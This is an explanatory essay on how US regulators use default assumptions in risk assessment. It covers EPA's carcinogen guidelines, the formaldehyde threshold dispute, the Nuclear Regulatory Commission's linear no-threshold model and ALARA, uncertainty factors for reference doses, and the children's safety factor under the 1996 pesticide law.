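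Some decisions, such as whether to approve a food additive, come up repeatedly. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take a dose that caused no observed harm in animals, divide it by 100, and compare the result with the amount a heavy consumer would eat. If consumption is lower, they approve the additive. They don't weigh its benefits, because Congress has already decided that safe additives may be sold.

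Senior officials can't review every such case, so they delegate the decisions to career staff, whom they can't easily dismiss for deciding badly. Companies have a similar problem when they let junior managers buy supplies, and they deal with it by setting spending limits. Wilson proposed that defaults similarly limit what government staff can decide for themselves. On this view, it makes sense for defaults to be cautious and for staff to need strong evidence before departing from them, along with assurance that the result will still serve the policy's purpose.

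A major regulation is different because officials have many options, the public disagrees about values, and a political appointee is accountable for the result. The appointee needs the most accurate estimate available, since a deliberately high one would distort any comparison of costs and benefits. Wilson would start from scientists' best general estimate and revise it with whatever is known about the particular case, without requiring that evidence to meet a special standard of proof.

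Wilson found seven kinds of decision that fitted his description, but he presented the link with delegation as a hypothesis. One piece of evidence is that the FDA judged additives by the 90th percentile of consumption, while the EPA judged pesticide residues by the stricter 99th. This difference would make sense if agencies adjusted their defaults to suit policy, because additives are useful in food and pesticide residues are not. However, Wilson saw no sign that either agency had chosen its figure for that reason.

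### EPA's 2005 guidelines

EPA took 11 years to finish revising its guidelines after the committee's report. Its proposal, EPA (1996), still used defaults to fill gaps in knowledge. Under the final version, in EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), assessors were to analyse all the relevant evidence first, instead of starting with the default, and use a default only where information was missing or too uncertain.

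EPA discussed both appendices and drew on each. Its defaults would still protect health, and its estimates would be more likely to overstate risk than understate it. But if the evidence on a chemical fitted both the default and a biologically based alternative, assessors would present both. EPA also varied the level of detail by purpose. Screening could use worst-case assumptions that would be inappropriate in a full assessment. Major decisions should have central estimates with upper and lower bounds where practicable.

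Members of the public asked EPA what evidence would justify departing from a default. EPA refused to set detailed criteria for using a default, calling such criteria "neither possible nor desirable", and said that its new practice of starting with the evidence "obviates a direct response" to such questions. But the questions still need an answer, because an assessor who starts with the evidence has to decide when it is too weak to use.

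The change formally shifted the burden of proof. A company no longer had to overcome a presumption in favour of the default, and EPA had to explain why the evidence was inadequate before using a default. The practical effect was smaller, because the guidelines still directed assessors to use protective defaults when they couldn't establish how a chemical causes cancer. Some commenters complained that the evidence needed to abandon the linear default would be very difficult or impossible to provide.

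### The "clearly superior" standard

A new National Research Council committee that included Finkel took up the subject again in *Science and Decisions* (2009). The committee worried that the 2005 policy left EPA with "no real defaults", since anyone could reopen any assumption in any assessment. For some chemicals, EPA might have to show that it had considered thousands of studies, many of little use. Many assessments were already taking 10 to 20 years, and the committee named disputes over defaults as one cause of delay. A brief look at recent assessments found that EPA hadn't yet begun reconsidering its general defaults wholesale.

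One unnamed member objected to EPA's contrast between data and defaults, because many defaults rest on decades of data about other chemicals. If the only evidence on a new chemical is an animal experiment, there may be no gap to fill, because much is already known about how to interpret such experiments. The member therefore argued that EPA should weigh the evidence for an alternative against the evidence for the default and shouldn't treat using fewer defaults as a goal.

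The committee recommended that EPA replace a default only when an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning that its plausibility clearly exceeds the default's. It compared this standard to proof beyond a reasonable doubt but said not to interpret it as a number. Anyone who wanted to depart from a default would again bear the burden of proof. Unlike Finkel's test, this standard doesn't require them to show that the default is implausible, and it applies equally to more cautious and less cautious alternatives.

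The committee required less evidence for telling officials about an alternative than for replacing the default. It said EPA should report a small number of other estimates if they are "comparably" plausible, even if each is probably wrong. The default would remain the main basis for the decision. The committee also said EPA should stop routinely stating that a risk "may be as small as zero" when there is no evidence for it.

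The proposals lead to different results in three situations:

| Proposal | A less cautious alternative has somewhat better support | A less cautious alternative has far better support, but the default is still plausible | A more cautious alternative has about equal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkel, 1994 | Keep the default | Keep the default | Adopt the alternative |
| McClellan and North, 1994 | Report both | Leave it to scientific judgement | Report both |
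| EPA, 2005 | Report both | Leave it to assessors, with no stated standard | Report both |
| Research Council, 2009 | Keep the default and report the alternative | Adopt the alternative | Keep the default and report the alternative |

"Clearly superior" is still vague, so the committee asked EPA to write specific criteria for each default within two to five years. EPA had already done this in a few areas. For example, it listed eight criteria, the first five of them required, for showing that a chemical causes thyroid tumours in rodents by disrupting thyroid hormones. The committee complained that even there, EPA asked for "enough information" on one point without saying how much was enough.

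Written criteria don't necessarily make departures from a default rare. A 1996 law requires an extra tenfold safety margin for children when EPA sets pesticide limits, unless evidence supports a different margin. EPA wrote a framework for making that judgement and found the extra margin unnecessary in 48 of 59 cases.

The committee was also concerned about defaults that EPA had never stated. When a chemical had too little data for a risk estimate, EPA's air, drinking water and hazardous waste programmes generally treated it as if it posed no risk worth regulating. A company that tested its chemical could therefore face a cautious estimate that it might have avoided by not testing. The committee wanted EPA to replace this with an explicit default based on the range of toxicity among tested chemicals, narrowed by what was known about the untested chemical's structure. It expected the full system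 to take 10 to 20 years to develop.

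## The no-threshold assumption for formaldehyde and for radiation

When EPA estimates a chemical's cancer risk at low doses by extending a straight line from high doses, it assumes that the chemical causes cancer the way radiation does, according to the 1994 report from the National Academies Press. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also assumes that the cancer risk from radiation follows a straight line down to low doses. Both agencies reconsidered the straight-line assumption in 2025 and 2026, after a change of administration. EPA proposed to abandon it for formaldehyde, while the Commission proposed to keep it but repeal the main rule that depends on it.

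If the linear no-threshold assumption is right, a million people who each receive a small dose will have as many extra cancers between them as a thousand people who each receive a dose a thousand times larger. If the smaller dose is below a threshold, the million people will have no extra cancers. Regulators mostly deal with small doses to many people, so their estimates of total harm depend heavily on whether they assume a threshold.

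### Why studies of low doses rarely settle the question

Researchers could in principle test the assumption by comparing people who received a low dose with people who received none. Suppose a fraction p of people get cancer anyway and the dose adds d to that fraction. With n people in each group, chance makes the difference between the groups vary with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

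n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/d)²

If 40% of people get cancer anyway and a dose adds one percentage point, a study needs about 38,000 people in each group, exposed and unexposed, to detect the increase. If the added risk is proportional to the dose, as the linear theory holds, a tenth of the dose adds a tenth of a point. The required group size is inversely proportional to the square of the increase, so each group then needs about 3.8 million people. At a hundredth of the dose, each group needs about 380 million, more than the population of the United States. Even a study of millions could mislead, because slightly more smoking in one group could easily produce a difference of a tenth of a point.

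Finding no effect doesn't prove a threshold exists. If 200 rats breathe a chemical and none gets a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A threshold and a shallow straight line would both fit that result. Scientists therefore argue mostly about biology, particularly whether a little DNA damage can start a cancer or whether cancer requires injuries that only high doses cause.

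### Formaldehyde in rats and monkeys

Formaldehyde is a gas that manufacturers use to make wood products, plastics and glues. The human body also produces small amounts of it. In an experiment that Kerns and colleagues published in 1983, rats that breathed 14.3 parts per million (ppm) developed many nasal cancers. A straight line drawn from that result predicts 37 tumours among the rats that breathed 5.6 ppm, but the researchers found two. At 2 ppm the line predicts 15, and they found none.

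These results rule out a straight line from 14.3 ppm down, but the risk could still be proportional to dose at low concentrations, with a much shallower slope. EPA's linearized multistage procedure allowed for this because its curve is straight only at low doses. In 1987 it gave an upper bound of 0.016 for lifetime exposure to 1 ppm, meaning the exposure would cause cancer in up to 16 of every 1,000 people.

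Researchers then looked for a better measure of dose than the concentration in the air. Formaldehyde binds DNA to nearby proteins, and the number of these cross-links in the nose indicates how much gas has reached the tissue. In rats, cross-links rose steeply at high concentrations, much as the tumours did. When EPA used cross-links to measure dose, its upper bound fell to 0.0028. Monkeys had fewer cross-links than rats at the same concentration, and people breathe more like monkeys than like rats. Using the monkey data reduced the upper bound again, to 0.00033.

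EPA had changed its estimate of how much formaldehyde reached the tissue, but it hadn't adopted a threshold. It also cautioned that nobody knew whether the cross-links helped cause the cancers. The Science Advisory Board reviewed the work in 1992 and asked EPA to add an estimate from studies of people and to report all the estimates with their uncertainties.

EPA never adopted the lower figures as its official estimate. Its public database of toxicity assessments, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), had listed the higher figure since 1989. In 2009 the IRIS entry, EPA's *Formaldehyde (CASRN 50-00-0)* (1989), still showed that its cancer assessment was last revised in May 1991.

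### The reassessment that ended in 2024

Meanwhile, the evidence that formaldehyde causes cancer in people was growing. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as "possibly" carcinogenic in 1981 and "probably" carcinogenic in 1987. In 2004 the agency classified it as carcinogenic, after studies of workers linked it to cancer of the nasopharynx, the part of the throat behind the nose. In 2009 the agency concluded that formaldehyde also causes leukaemia.

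EPA released a new draft assessment in 2010, and the National Research Council reviewed it in 2011. The reviewers couldn't tell how EPA had found, selected and weighed its studies. They asked for clear criteria, standard tables of evidence and a much shorter text. According to the National Academies' *Review of EPA's 2022 Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (2023), EPA completed a revised draft in 2017, suspended work in 2018 and resumed in 2021. The version it released in April 2022 was 2,040 pages long, including appendices.

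The suspension alone accounted for about three years of this delay, and much of the work went into documenting how EPA had reached its conclusions. New evidence doesn't explain most of the delay, because, as the National Academies reviewers noted, most of the critical cancer studies were at least eight years old by 2023.

EPA published the final assessment in August 2024, concluding that formaldehyde causes nasopharyngeal cancer, sinus cancer and myeloid leukaemia in people. It based its risk estimate on nasopharyngeal cancer alone because it had too little confidence in the figures for leukaemia. EPA's *Human Health Hazard Assessment for Formaldehyde* (2024) gives the estimated risk as 0.013 at 1 ppm for lifetime exposure, including an allowance for children's greater sensitivity, or 0.0079 for exposure only in adulthood.

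EPA has expressed these estimates in different units. The 1989 database entry gave the risk as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for each microgram per cubic metre. One ppm of formaldehyde is about 1,230 micrograms per cubic metre, so the entry is equivalent to 0.016 at 1 ppm. In the same unit, the estimates are:

| Date | Evidence used | Extra lifetime risk at 1 ppm | Share of the 1987 figure | What EPA did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
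| 1987 | Rat tumours and concentration in air | 0.016 | 100% | Listed it in IRIS from 1989 |
| About 1991 | Rat tumours and cross-links in rats | 0.0028 | 18% | Never listed it |
| About 1991 | Rat tumours and cross-links in monkeys | 0.00033 | 2% | Never listed it |
| 2024 | Nasopharyngeal cancer in people | 0.013 | 81% | Listed it and used it to assess risks to workers |
| 2025 (draft) | Irritation in volunteers | No estimate, because of an assumed threshold | n/a | Proposed to stop using the 2024 figure |

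When EPA switched from case-specific estimates based on animal tissue to data on people, its estimate rose to about 40 times the figure from monkeys, close to the original default. In their 1994 National Academies appendix, McClellan and North had written that research on formaldehyde narrowed the range of possible risks from 0–0.016 to 0–0.00033. The 2024 estimate is far above the top of the narrower range. That range allowed for uncertainty within one account of how formaldehyde causes nasal cancer, but not for the possibility that the account was wrong or that the gas causes other cancers.

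The return to a higher number doesn't prove the default was right. The early estimates came from nasal tumours in rats, while the 2024 estimate came from a different cancer in people. EPA also had to extend a line from the exposures in the human studies down to lower ones, so the 2024 estimate assumes there is no threshold. If there is one, then at low concentrations the risk could be zero and both the 1987 and 2024 figures would be too high.

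### EPA's threshold proposal

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk and, if so, to restrict it. In December 2024 EPA found that formaldehyde poses such a risk, relying partly on the new cancer estimate. A year later, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) kept that conclusion but proposed a threshold. It treated 0.3 ppm, a level meant to prevent eye and nose irritation, as low enough to prevent cancer too.

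The biological argument for a threshold resembles the one for chloroform, in that high concentrations kill cells in the nose and cancers develop as the tissue grows back. In rats this extra growth begins at about 2 ppm and doesn't occur at about 1 ppm. Irritation starts at even lower concentrations, so preventing it should also prevent the injuries that lead to cancer. The World Health Organization endorsed a threshold for formaldehyde in 2010, noting that studies had found no excess nasopharyngeal cancer at average exposures up to about 1 ppm. Many members of EPA's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, the outside experts who review its work under the Act, also favoured a threshold in 2024.

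In its comments on the draft, California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) disagreed, arguing that formaldehyde also damages DNA directly and causes mutations even without killing cells. EPA's 2005 guidelines call for assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk at low doses when a chemical acts this way, or when nobody has established how it causes cancer. OEHHA added that cancer risk depends on how long people breathe the gas as well as on its concentration, so a level that prevents brief irritation may not be safe for a lifetime.

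Both sides could cite expert reviewers. The National Academies panel that reviewed the 2022 draft had accepted that mutations probably contribute to these cancers, and a minority of EPA's chemicals committee agreed. EPA replied in 2025 that the panel hadn't carried out its own assessment of the hazard, whereas the agency had asked the chemicals committee to evaluate the studies critically. California answered that the panel, unlike the committee, had reached a consensus.

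The disagreement makes a large difference to the estimated risk. Under the 2024 estimate, a person who breathed 0.3 ppm for life would have an extra cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000. The 2025 draft treats the cancer risk at that concentration as negligible.

EPA's evidence for 0.3 ppm also has a weakness. Its table of results shows that people in one of its four key experiments reported discomfort at 0.24 ppm after the first two hours, although the agency wrote that volunteers in the four experiments had shown no effects from constant exposure to 0.5 ppm or less. EPA also removed an allowance for differences between people, which raised the level it considered safe for short exposures from about 0.17 to 0.3 ppm.

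EPA had almost the same evidence in December 2025 as it had a year earlier. Researchers had published the four experiments between 1983 and 2013, and the chemicals committee had issued its report in August 2024, before EPA completed the evaluation it now wanted to revise. EPA attributed its earlier reliance on the IRIS estimates to "direction from EPA leadership at the time". It cited the committee's criticisms and a 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" as reasons to reconsider them.

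EPA's position therefore changed because new leaders gave more weight to one group of advisers. Their predecessors had also chosen which advisers to follow, and the scientific case for a threshold is older than either decision. EPA could instead have presented both estimates, as its 2005 guidelines allow. A split among its advisers would probably not have met the stricter "clearly superior" standard that the National Research Council proposed in 2009.

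Chemical manufacturers had lobbied against the linear estimate. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council (2024), called the IRIS assessment "unfit for regulatory decision-making" in its response to the final version. *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), from the Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that the new draft closely followed lobbyists' comments. That similarity doesn't settle whether the comments were right. EPA also decided that the revision needed no further peer review because, in its view, it was carrying out earlier reviewers' recommendations.

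The immediate effects would be limited. Workers' inhalation of formaldehyde would no longer count towards the finding of unreasonable risk for five kinds of use, including recycling and laboratory work, but EPA would still have to write restrictions. In September 2026, EPA's public status page, *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*, still listed the memorandum as a draft.

### Radiation limits and the duty to stay below them

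The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits radiation doses, generally to 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for members of the public (a sievert is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological harm). It also requires nuclear plants, hospitals and universities to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. If a hospital could cheaply add shielding that would cut a technician's annual dose from 20 millisieverts to 5, ALARA would require it to do so, even though both doses are below the limit.

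ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") follows from the linear no-threshold assumption. If every dose carries some risk, a worker just below the limit is only slightly safer than one just above it, and reducing the dose further will still prevent some cancers. The word "reasonably" lets regulators weigh that benefit against the cost. If doses below some level were harmless, money spent on reducing them further would be wasted.

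Critics of the assumption point out that cells repair damaged DNA. Much of the evidence on cancer and radiation comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses almost instantly, whereas workers receive theirs over years, which gives their cells more time to make repairs. Researchers have also found no clear excess of cancer on the coast of Kerala, India, where the sand is naturally radioactive. But a study of tens of thousands of people can easily miss a small effect, for the reasons given above.

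Defenders reply that repair is imperfect and that one badly repaired break could start a cancer. Their best direct evidence comes from a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States (Richardson and colleagues, 2023). Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers whose lifetime total was below 100 milligray, a range that many critics consider harmless. This is strong evidence against a threshold near the top of that range, but it can't exclude one at the much smaller doses that the public receives. Workers may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't fully measure, such as how much they smoke.

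In 2015 the Commission received three petitions asking it to stop relying on the assumption. The petitioners were specialists in nuclear medicine and radiation safety and their supporters, some of whom argued that low doses are beneficial. One petitioner, Carol Marcus, also asked the Commission to abolish ALARA and raise the public's dose limit to match the limit for workers.

The Commission denied all three petitions in August 2021. It said the petitioners hadn't provided an adequate basis for abandoning the assumption, and that the main national and international advisory bodies on radiation still supported it. It acknowledged uncertainty about low doses but found no convincing evidence of a threshold. As with EPA's defaults, the burden of proof was on those who wanted a change.

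### The 2025 executive order and the proposed rule

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Commission to "reconsider reliance" on the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he also told it to consider "determinate radiation limits". The order was part of an effort to quadruple American nuclear power. It criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA before the Commission acted.

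Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed better data before changing its radiation rules (American Nuclear Society, *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*, 2026). She thought weakening the rules without new evidence wouldn't speed up nuclear construction, and she described public consultation as "sparse and rushed". In February, the Commission (2026) had told state radiation officials that a separate presidential order now required a different review process for its rules, which changed how and when it could consult outsiders.

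The Commission's proposal, released on 1 July 2026, would keep the dose limits for workers and the public and replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which employers must take more precautions as workers' potential doses approach the limit. The proposal retains the linear no-threshold model but narrows where it applies, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). It would also raise the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material that plants release into air and water, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. Existing licensees could keep their current radiation programmes.

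The Commission therefore reached much the same scientific conclusion as in 2021, despite the order's criticism of the model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objected that the Commission had confirmed the science while weakening the protections based on it.

The Commission's position is consistent, because the assumption describes a risk and doesn't determine how much of it society should accept. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) describes an interview in which Ho Nieh, the Commission's chairman, compared ALARA to a second rule for drivers who already have to obey a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Driving at 45 is usually safer than driving at 55, but the law doesn't require it. A regulator could similarly decide that the risk below a dose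 limit is small enough to accept. But that is a policy decision, and the Commission would need to defend it as one.

The Commission gave a different kind of reassurance, saying that the dose limits are well below the levels associated with health effects (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). On the linear theory, doses at those limits may still have effects that are too small to detect. If the graded approach let a group of workers' average dose rise from 2 millisieverts a year to 10, their expected number of radiation-induced cancers would rise fivefold, though probably too few people would be affected for anyone to notice the increase.

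It is uncertain how much doses would rise. Nieh expected little change at large existing reactors and thought the main benefit would go to companies designing smaller ones, because they would have clearer requirements to meet. The public could comment until 31 August 2026, and the Commission expected to issue final rules in November, according to speakers at a meeting covered by the American Institute of Physics.

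## Uncertainty factors for chemicals

EPA's linear default applies to cancer. For most other harms, such as liver damage or birth defects, the agency assumes that some dose is safe and has to estimate that dose. The evidence usually comes from animals, so EPA takes a dose that seemed harmless to them and divides it by several uncertainty factors, often 10 each, to allow for what it doesn't know. The result is the reference dose, an amount that people, including sensitive groups, could probably take in every day for life without appreciable risk. Uncertainty factors serve much the same purpose as safety buffers in AI testing, but scientists have had decades to check the factors against data.

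### How EPA sets a reference dose

The formula is a single division:

reference dose = starting dose ÷ (A × H × S × L × D)

Each letter stands for a gap in the evidence. A factor is 1 if the gap doesn't exist.

| Factor | What it allows for | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| A | People may be more sensitive than the test animals | 10, or 3 if EPA has already adjusted for how the body handles the substance |
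| H | Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 |
| S | The study lasted months, but people's exposure may last a lifetime | 10 |
| L | Every dose in the study did some harm, so EPA has to start from a harmful one | 10, or less if the harm was slight |
| D | Important studies are missing | 3 if EPA lacks either a study of harm before birth or a two-generation study of reproduction, 10 if it lacks both |

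The 3 is a rounded version of the square root of 10, about 3.16. Two factors of 3 therefore multiply to 10, not 9.

Suppose rats eat a chemical for three months and show no harm at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and nobody has done a two-generation study. EPA divides that dose by 3,000 (10 each for A, H and S, and 3 for D), which gives a reference dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day. If the manufacturer pays for a lifetime study and the rats still show no harm at 30, S falls to 1 and the reference dose rises tenfold. This gives companies a reason to fill gaps, although a longer study might also reveal harm at a lower dose.

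The starting dose has traditionally been the highest one at which researchers saw no harm. But small studies easily miss harm, so weaker testing can lead to a higher reference dose. A panel of agency scientists warned in EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) that a typical long-term study, with about 50 animals in each group, can't reliably detect effects that occur in fewer than about 10% of them. A dose with no observed harm may therefore have harmed several animals.

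EPA now prefers to start from a benchmark dose, according to FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Analysts fit a curve to all the results, find the dose that produces a chosen small response, such as harm in 10% of animals, and use the lower end of that dose's confidence interval. A smaller study gives a wider interval and so a lower starting dose, which removes the reward for weak testing.

EPA used this method for methylmercury, a pollutant that people get mainly from fish. Researchers had tested children in the Faroe Islands whose mothers had consumed it during pregnancy. On a test of naming objects, the benchmark corresponded to a daily intake of 1.081 micrograms per kilogram of the mother's body weight. The data came from people, so EPA needed no animal factor. It divided by 10 in total and rounded the result to 0.1. Other tests and a study in New Zealand gave starting doses from 0.447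 to 1.920, but most of the resulting reference doses were also 0.1. The panel took this as strong support for the figure. Rounding hid some of the spread, since starting doses of 0.596 and 1.454 both led to 0.1.

The choice of starting dose can affect a chemical's limit as much as an uncertainty factor does. For years, EPA based its long-term limit for the herbicide metolachlor on a dog study that found no harm at 9.7 milligrams per kilogram. In 2019 it proposed using an older rat study that found no harm at 26 milligrams per kilogram, which would have raised the limit 2.7-fold without changing any uncertainty factors.

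If all five factors were 10, EPA would divide by 100,000. The 2002 panel considered this inappropriate because a chemical with so many gaps probably has too little data for any reference dose. It recommended a maximum of 3,000 and advised against setting a reference dose that needs a full factor of 10 in four or more areas. The cap prevents unreasonably low reference doses, but it also means that EPA may set none for the least-studied chemicals. EPA programmes often treated those chemicals as harmless.

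### Where the tens came from, and whether they are large enough

Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, traces the hundredfold margin to a 1954 paper by Lehman and Fitzhugh, two FDA scientists. Regulators came to treat the margin as the product of two factors of 10, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people. Much of the research on whether these factors are big enough came decades later.

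The factor for differences among people has fairly good support. Renwick and Lazarus examined how much people vary in handling and responding to chemicals, and concluded in 1998 that a factor of 10 would protect more than 99% of the population, though even 1% of Americans is more than three million people. But the 2002 panel noted that these evaluations hadn't specifically considered children. Calabrese found in 2001 that the young are often more susceptible than adults, but that the reverse is also fairly common. Older people can be more sensitive because their kidneys clear some chemicals more slowly, and genetic differences occasionally exceed a factor of 10.

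EPA has rarely lowered this factor. By 1996 it had done so for 15 of 392 reference values, including the equivalent values for air. For nitrate, nitrite and fluoride it used a factor of 1, because it had data on the infants or children most at risk.

Two studies found that the harmful dose was often about three times the harmless one, and only occasionally ten times. This suggests that an uncertainty factor of 10 is usually generous for estimating a harmless dose from a harmful one, but the panel cautioned against relying on the ratio. Researchers choose the doses in advance, so the ratio partly reflects the spacing they chose.

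The animal factor is harder to check because scientists rarely have data on whether human tissue is more sensitive than animal tissue to the same amount of a chemical. They know more about how much of a dose reaches the tissue in each species.

### Replacing part of a factor with measurements

Toxicologists therefore split each of the two factors. One part, called toxicokinetics, covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a substance. The other, toxicodynamics, covers how strongly the tissue responds to what reaches it. In 1993 Renwick proposed dividing each 10 into 4 for kinetics and 2.5 for dynamics. EPA divides them equally:

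A × H = (3.16 × 3.16) × (3.16 × 3.16) = 100

An assessor who has measured one of the four parts can use that measurement and keep the defaults for the other three. If people need only half a rat's dose per kilogram to reach the same blood concentration, the kinetic part of A becomes 2. A is then 2 × 3.16, or about 6.3, and the combined factor falls from 100 to about 63. If people need only an eighth of the rat's dose, the kinetic part becomes 8, A is about 25, and the combined factor rises from 100 to about 250.

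When nobody has measured how animals and humans process a chemical, body size provides a rough substitute. Small animals generally process chemicals faster for their weight, and the 2002 panel suggested kinetic adjustments of about 7 for mice, 4 for rats and 2 for rabbits. Multiplying by another 3 for dynamics would give a total of 21 for a mouse study, about twice the usual default, but only 6 for a rabbit study.

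By 2001, EPA was proposing to use measured values for boron. Its *Guidance for Applying Quantitative Data to Develop Data-Derived Extrapolation Factors* (2014) sets out a general method and includes case studies of actual chemicals. Under this method, EPA can replace part of a default and keep the rest, so a company can get credit for good evidence on one question without having to settle the others.

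But the panel expected that many substances would have too little data to replace the defaults. It observed that the amount of data often depends on a chemical's economic importance, as with gasoline and the male-rat tumours. Most usable measurements concerned kinetic differences between species, so the other three parts usually stayed at their default values.

### What happens when cautious factors multiply

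If each uncertainty factor is cautious, their product is more cautious than any one of them, because a chemical is unlikely to be near the worst case in every respect at once. We can calculate how much more cautious it is with the lognormal distribution, which Finkel used to compare average and high-end cancer risks.

Suppose the correct value of each factor follows such a distribution across chemicals, with m and s as the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm. A regulator who sets each factor at the 95th percentile sets its logarithm to m + 1.645s. Multiplying n such factors adds their logarithms, which gives nm + 1.645ns.

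The logarithm of the correct product has mean nm. If the factors are independent, their variances add, so its standard deviation is s√n. The regulator's product therefore lies

1.645ns ÷ s√n = 1.645√n

standard deviations above the middle. For two factors this is 2.33, which is the 99th percentile. For three it is 2.85, or about the 99.8th.

The excess can be large. Each factor in the table has a median of 3 and a 95th percentile of 10, which is roughly what researchers found for the step from harmful to harmless doses.

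| Number of factors | Product of the tens | Percentile of the product | Divisor that would cover 95% of chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95th | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 99th | 49 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.8th | 220 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.95th | 900 |

With three factors, the regulator divides by between four and five times as much as 95% coverage requires. With four, it divides by eleven times as much, though EPA's cap of 3,000 would reduce this to about three times.

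This calculation assumes that each factor of 10 is at the 95th percentile. If each is only at the 80th, three together reach about the 93rd. If each is at the median, so that half of all chemicals need a larger factor, the product is also at the median and multiplying adds no caution. The factors may also be correlated. If the chemicals that are much more toxic to people than to rats are also the ones on which people differ most from each other, the same chemicals will tend to need large values of both factors. With perfect correlation, the product stays at the 95th percentile however many factors are multiplied.

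The factors also deal with only one chemical at a time, although people take in many, some of which act on the body in the same way. As the panel noted, EPA applies no factor for harm that a study was too small to detect.

EPA made a similar reply to the concern that combining cautious assumptions exaggerates exposure at hazardous waste sites. In answers that the National Research Council published in 2009, EPA said that it mixes average and high values. It uses an average for adult body weight. It assumes that a child swallows 200 milligrams of soil a day, which is only around the 65th percentile, and the top tenth of children may swallow more than 1,000 milligrams.

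Analysts could use probabilistic methods to estimate how cautious a particular reference dose is. They replace each factor with a distribution based on chemicals that have both kinds of study, such as short and long ones. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. From the results, analysts can find the divisor that covers 95% of them, or another share that officials choose. Swartout, Price and colleagues (1997) worked on such limits for EPA's factors and their effect on the reference dose in *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose*.

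The 2002 panel recommended only that EPA evaluate these probabilistic methods further, because data on how people differ were usually lacking. In 2007, EPA's office for pesticides and toxic substances said it still had no established way to quantify the uncertainty from missing toxicity studies. Assessors can therefore use probabilistic methods to measure the excess caution from multiplying well-studied factors, but not to estimate how likely it is that a missing study would show greater toxicity.

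### The children's factor in the 1996 pesticide law

EPA's scientists can revise their ordinary factors, but Congress wrote the extra tenfold margin for children into law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. Together with the usual hundredfold margin, it reduces the acceptable dose of a pesticide to a thousandth of the dose that seemed harmless in animals. EPA may use a different margin "only if, on the basis of reliable data, such margin will be safe" for children. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a margin below tenfold, but how strict the standard is depends on how EPA interprets "reliable data".

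In practice, EPA considers whether it has all the required toxicity studies and good data on exposure, and whether the young seem especially sensitive. Evidence that a pesticide harms the young doesn't by itself keep the extra factor in place. If EPA knows the dose at which the harm begins, it can use that dose as the starting point and apply the ordinary factors.

Counts by Congress's auditors, in GAO's *Children and Pesticides* (2000) and a 2013 report, and by Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, show how often EPA departed from the default:

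| Count | Cases | No extra factor | Between 1 and 10 | Tenfold | Above tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1996 to March 2000 | 105 pesticides | 53% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| GAO, 1996 to 2012 | 412 decisions | 61% | 15% | 22% | 3% |
| Naidenko, 2011 to 2019, long-term exposure through food, excluding organophosphates | 41 pesticides | 88% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Naidenko, 2015 to 2018, organophosphates | 12 pesticides | 8% | 0% | 92% | 0% |

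Organophosphates are insecticides that interfere with an enzyme the nervous system needs. EPA decided in 2015 to keep the full factor for the whole group because it was unsure what level of exposure harms the developing human brain.

Outside that group, EPA had come to apply the legal default in only a minority of cases. This could mean that the default worked, because it gave manufacturers a strong reason to supply the missing studies, or that EPA accepted weak evidence. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

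Naidenko called EPA's record a missed opportunity and pointed out that, outside the organophosphates, the agency usually added a factor because of gaps in the data. She also described cases in which EPA lowered the factor on evidence that outsiders couldn't easily check. In 1998, EPA scientists recommended a factor of 10 for the fungicide tebuconazole after finding malformations in animals' nervous systems, but from 2008 the agency used 3, citing an unpublished analysis. Consumers Union, which had praised the law as probably the most important environmental legislation of the 1990s, found that only 13 of 82 early decisions on organophosphates used the full tenfold factor.

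The argument for reducing the factor is that it partly duplicates the others. EPA's 2002 panel thought the ordinary factors, properly applied, would cover most concerns about children, including missing studies of the young. When GAO interviewed eight outside experts, those from industry said EPA's decisions were generally what they expected and adequately explained. All five academics were surprised by how often EPA reduced the factor and raised concerns about how clearly it explained its reasons.

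Changing the factor doesn't always change the limit. By April 2000, EPA had reassessed 1,833 residue limits under the new requirements and left 78% of them unchanged. It lowered 139, raised 175 and revoked 98. Officials said they had set many of the old limits cautiously enough to meet the new requirements. But EPA hadn't yet finished reassessing the organophosphates, where the factor was likely to matter most.

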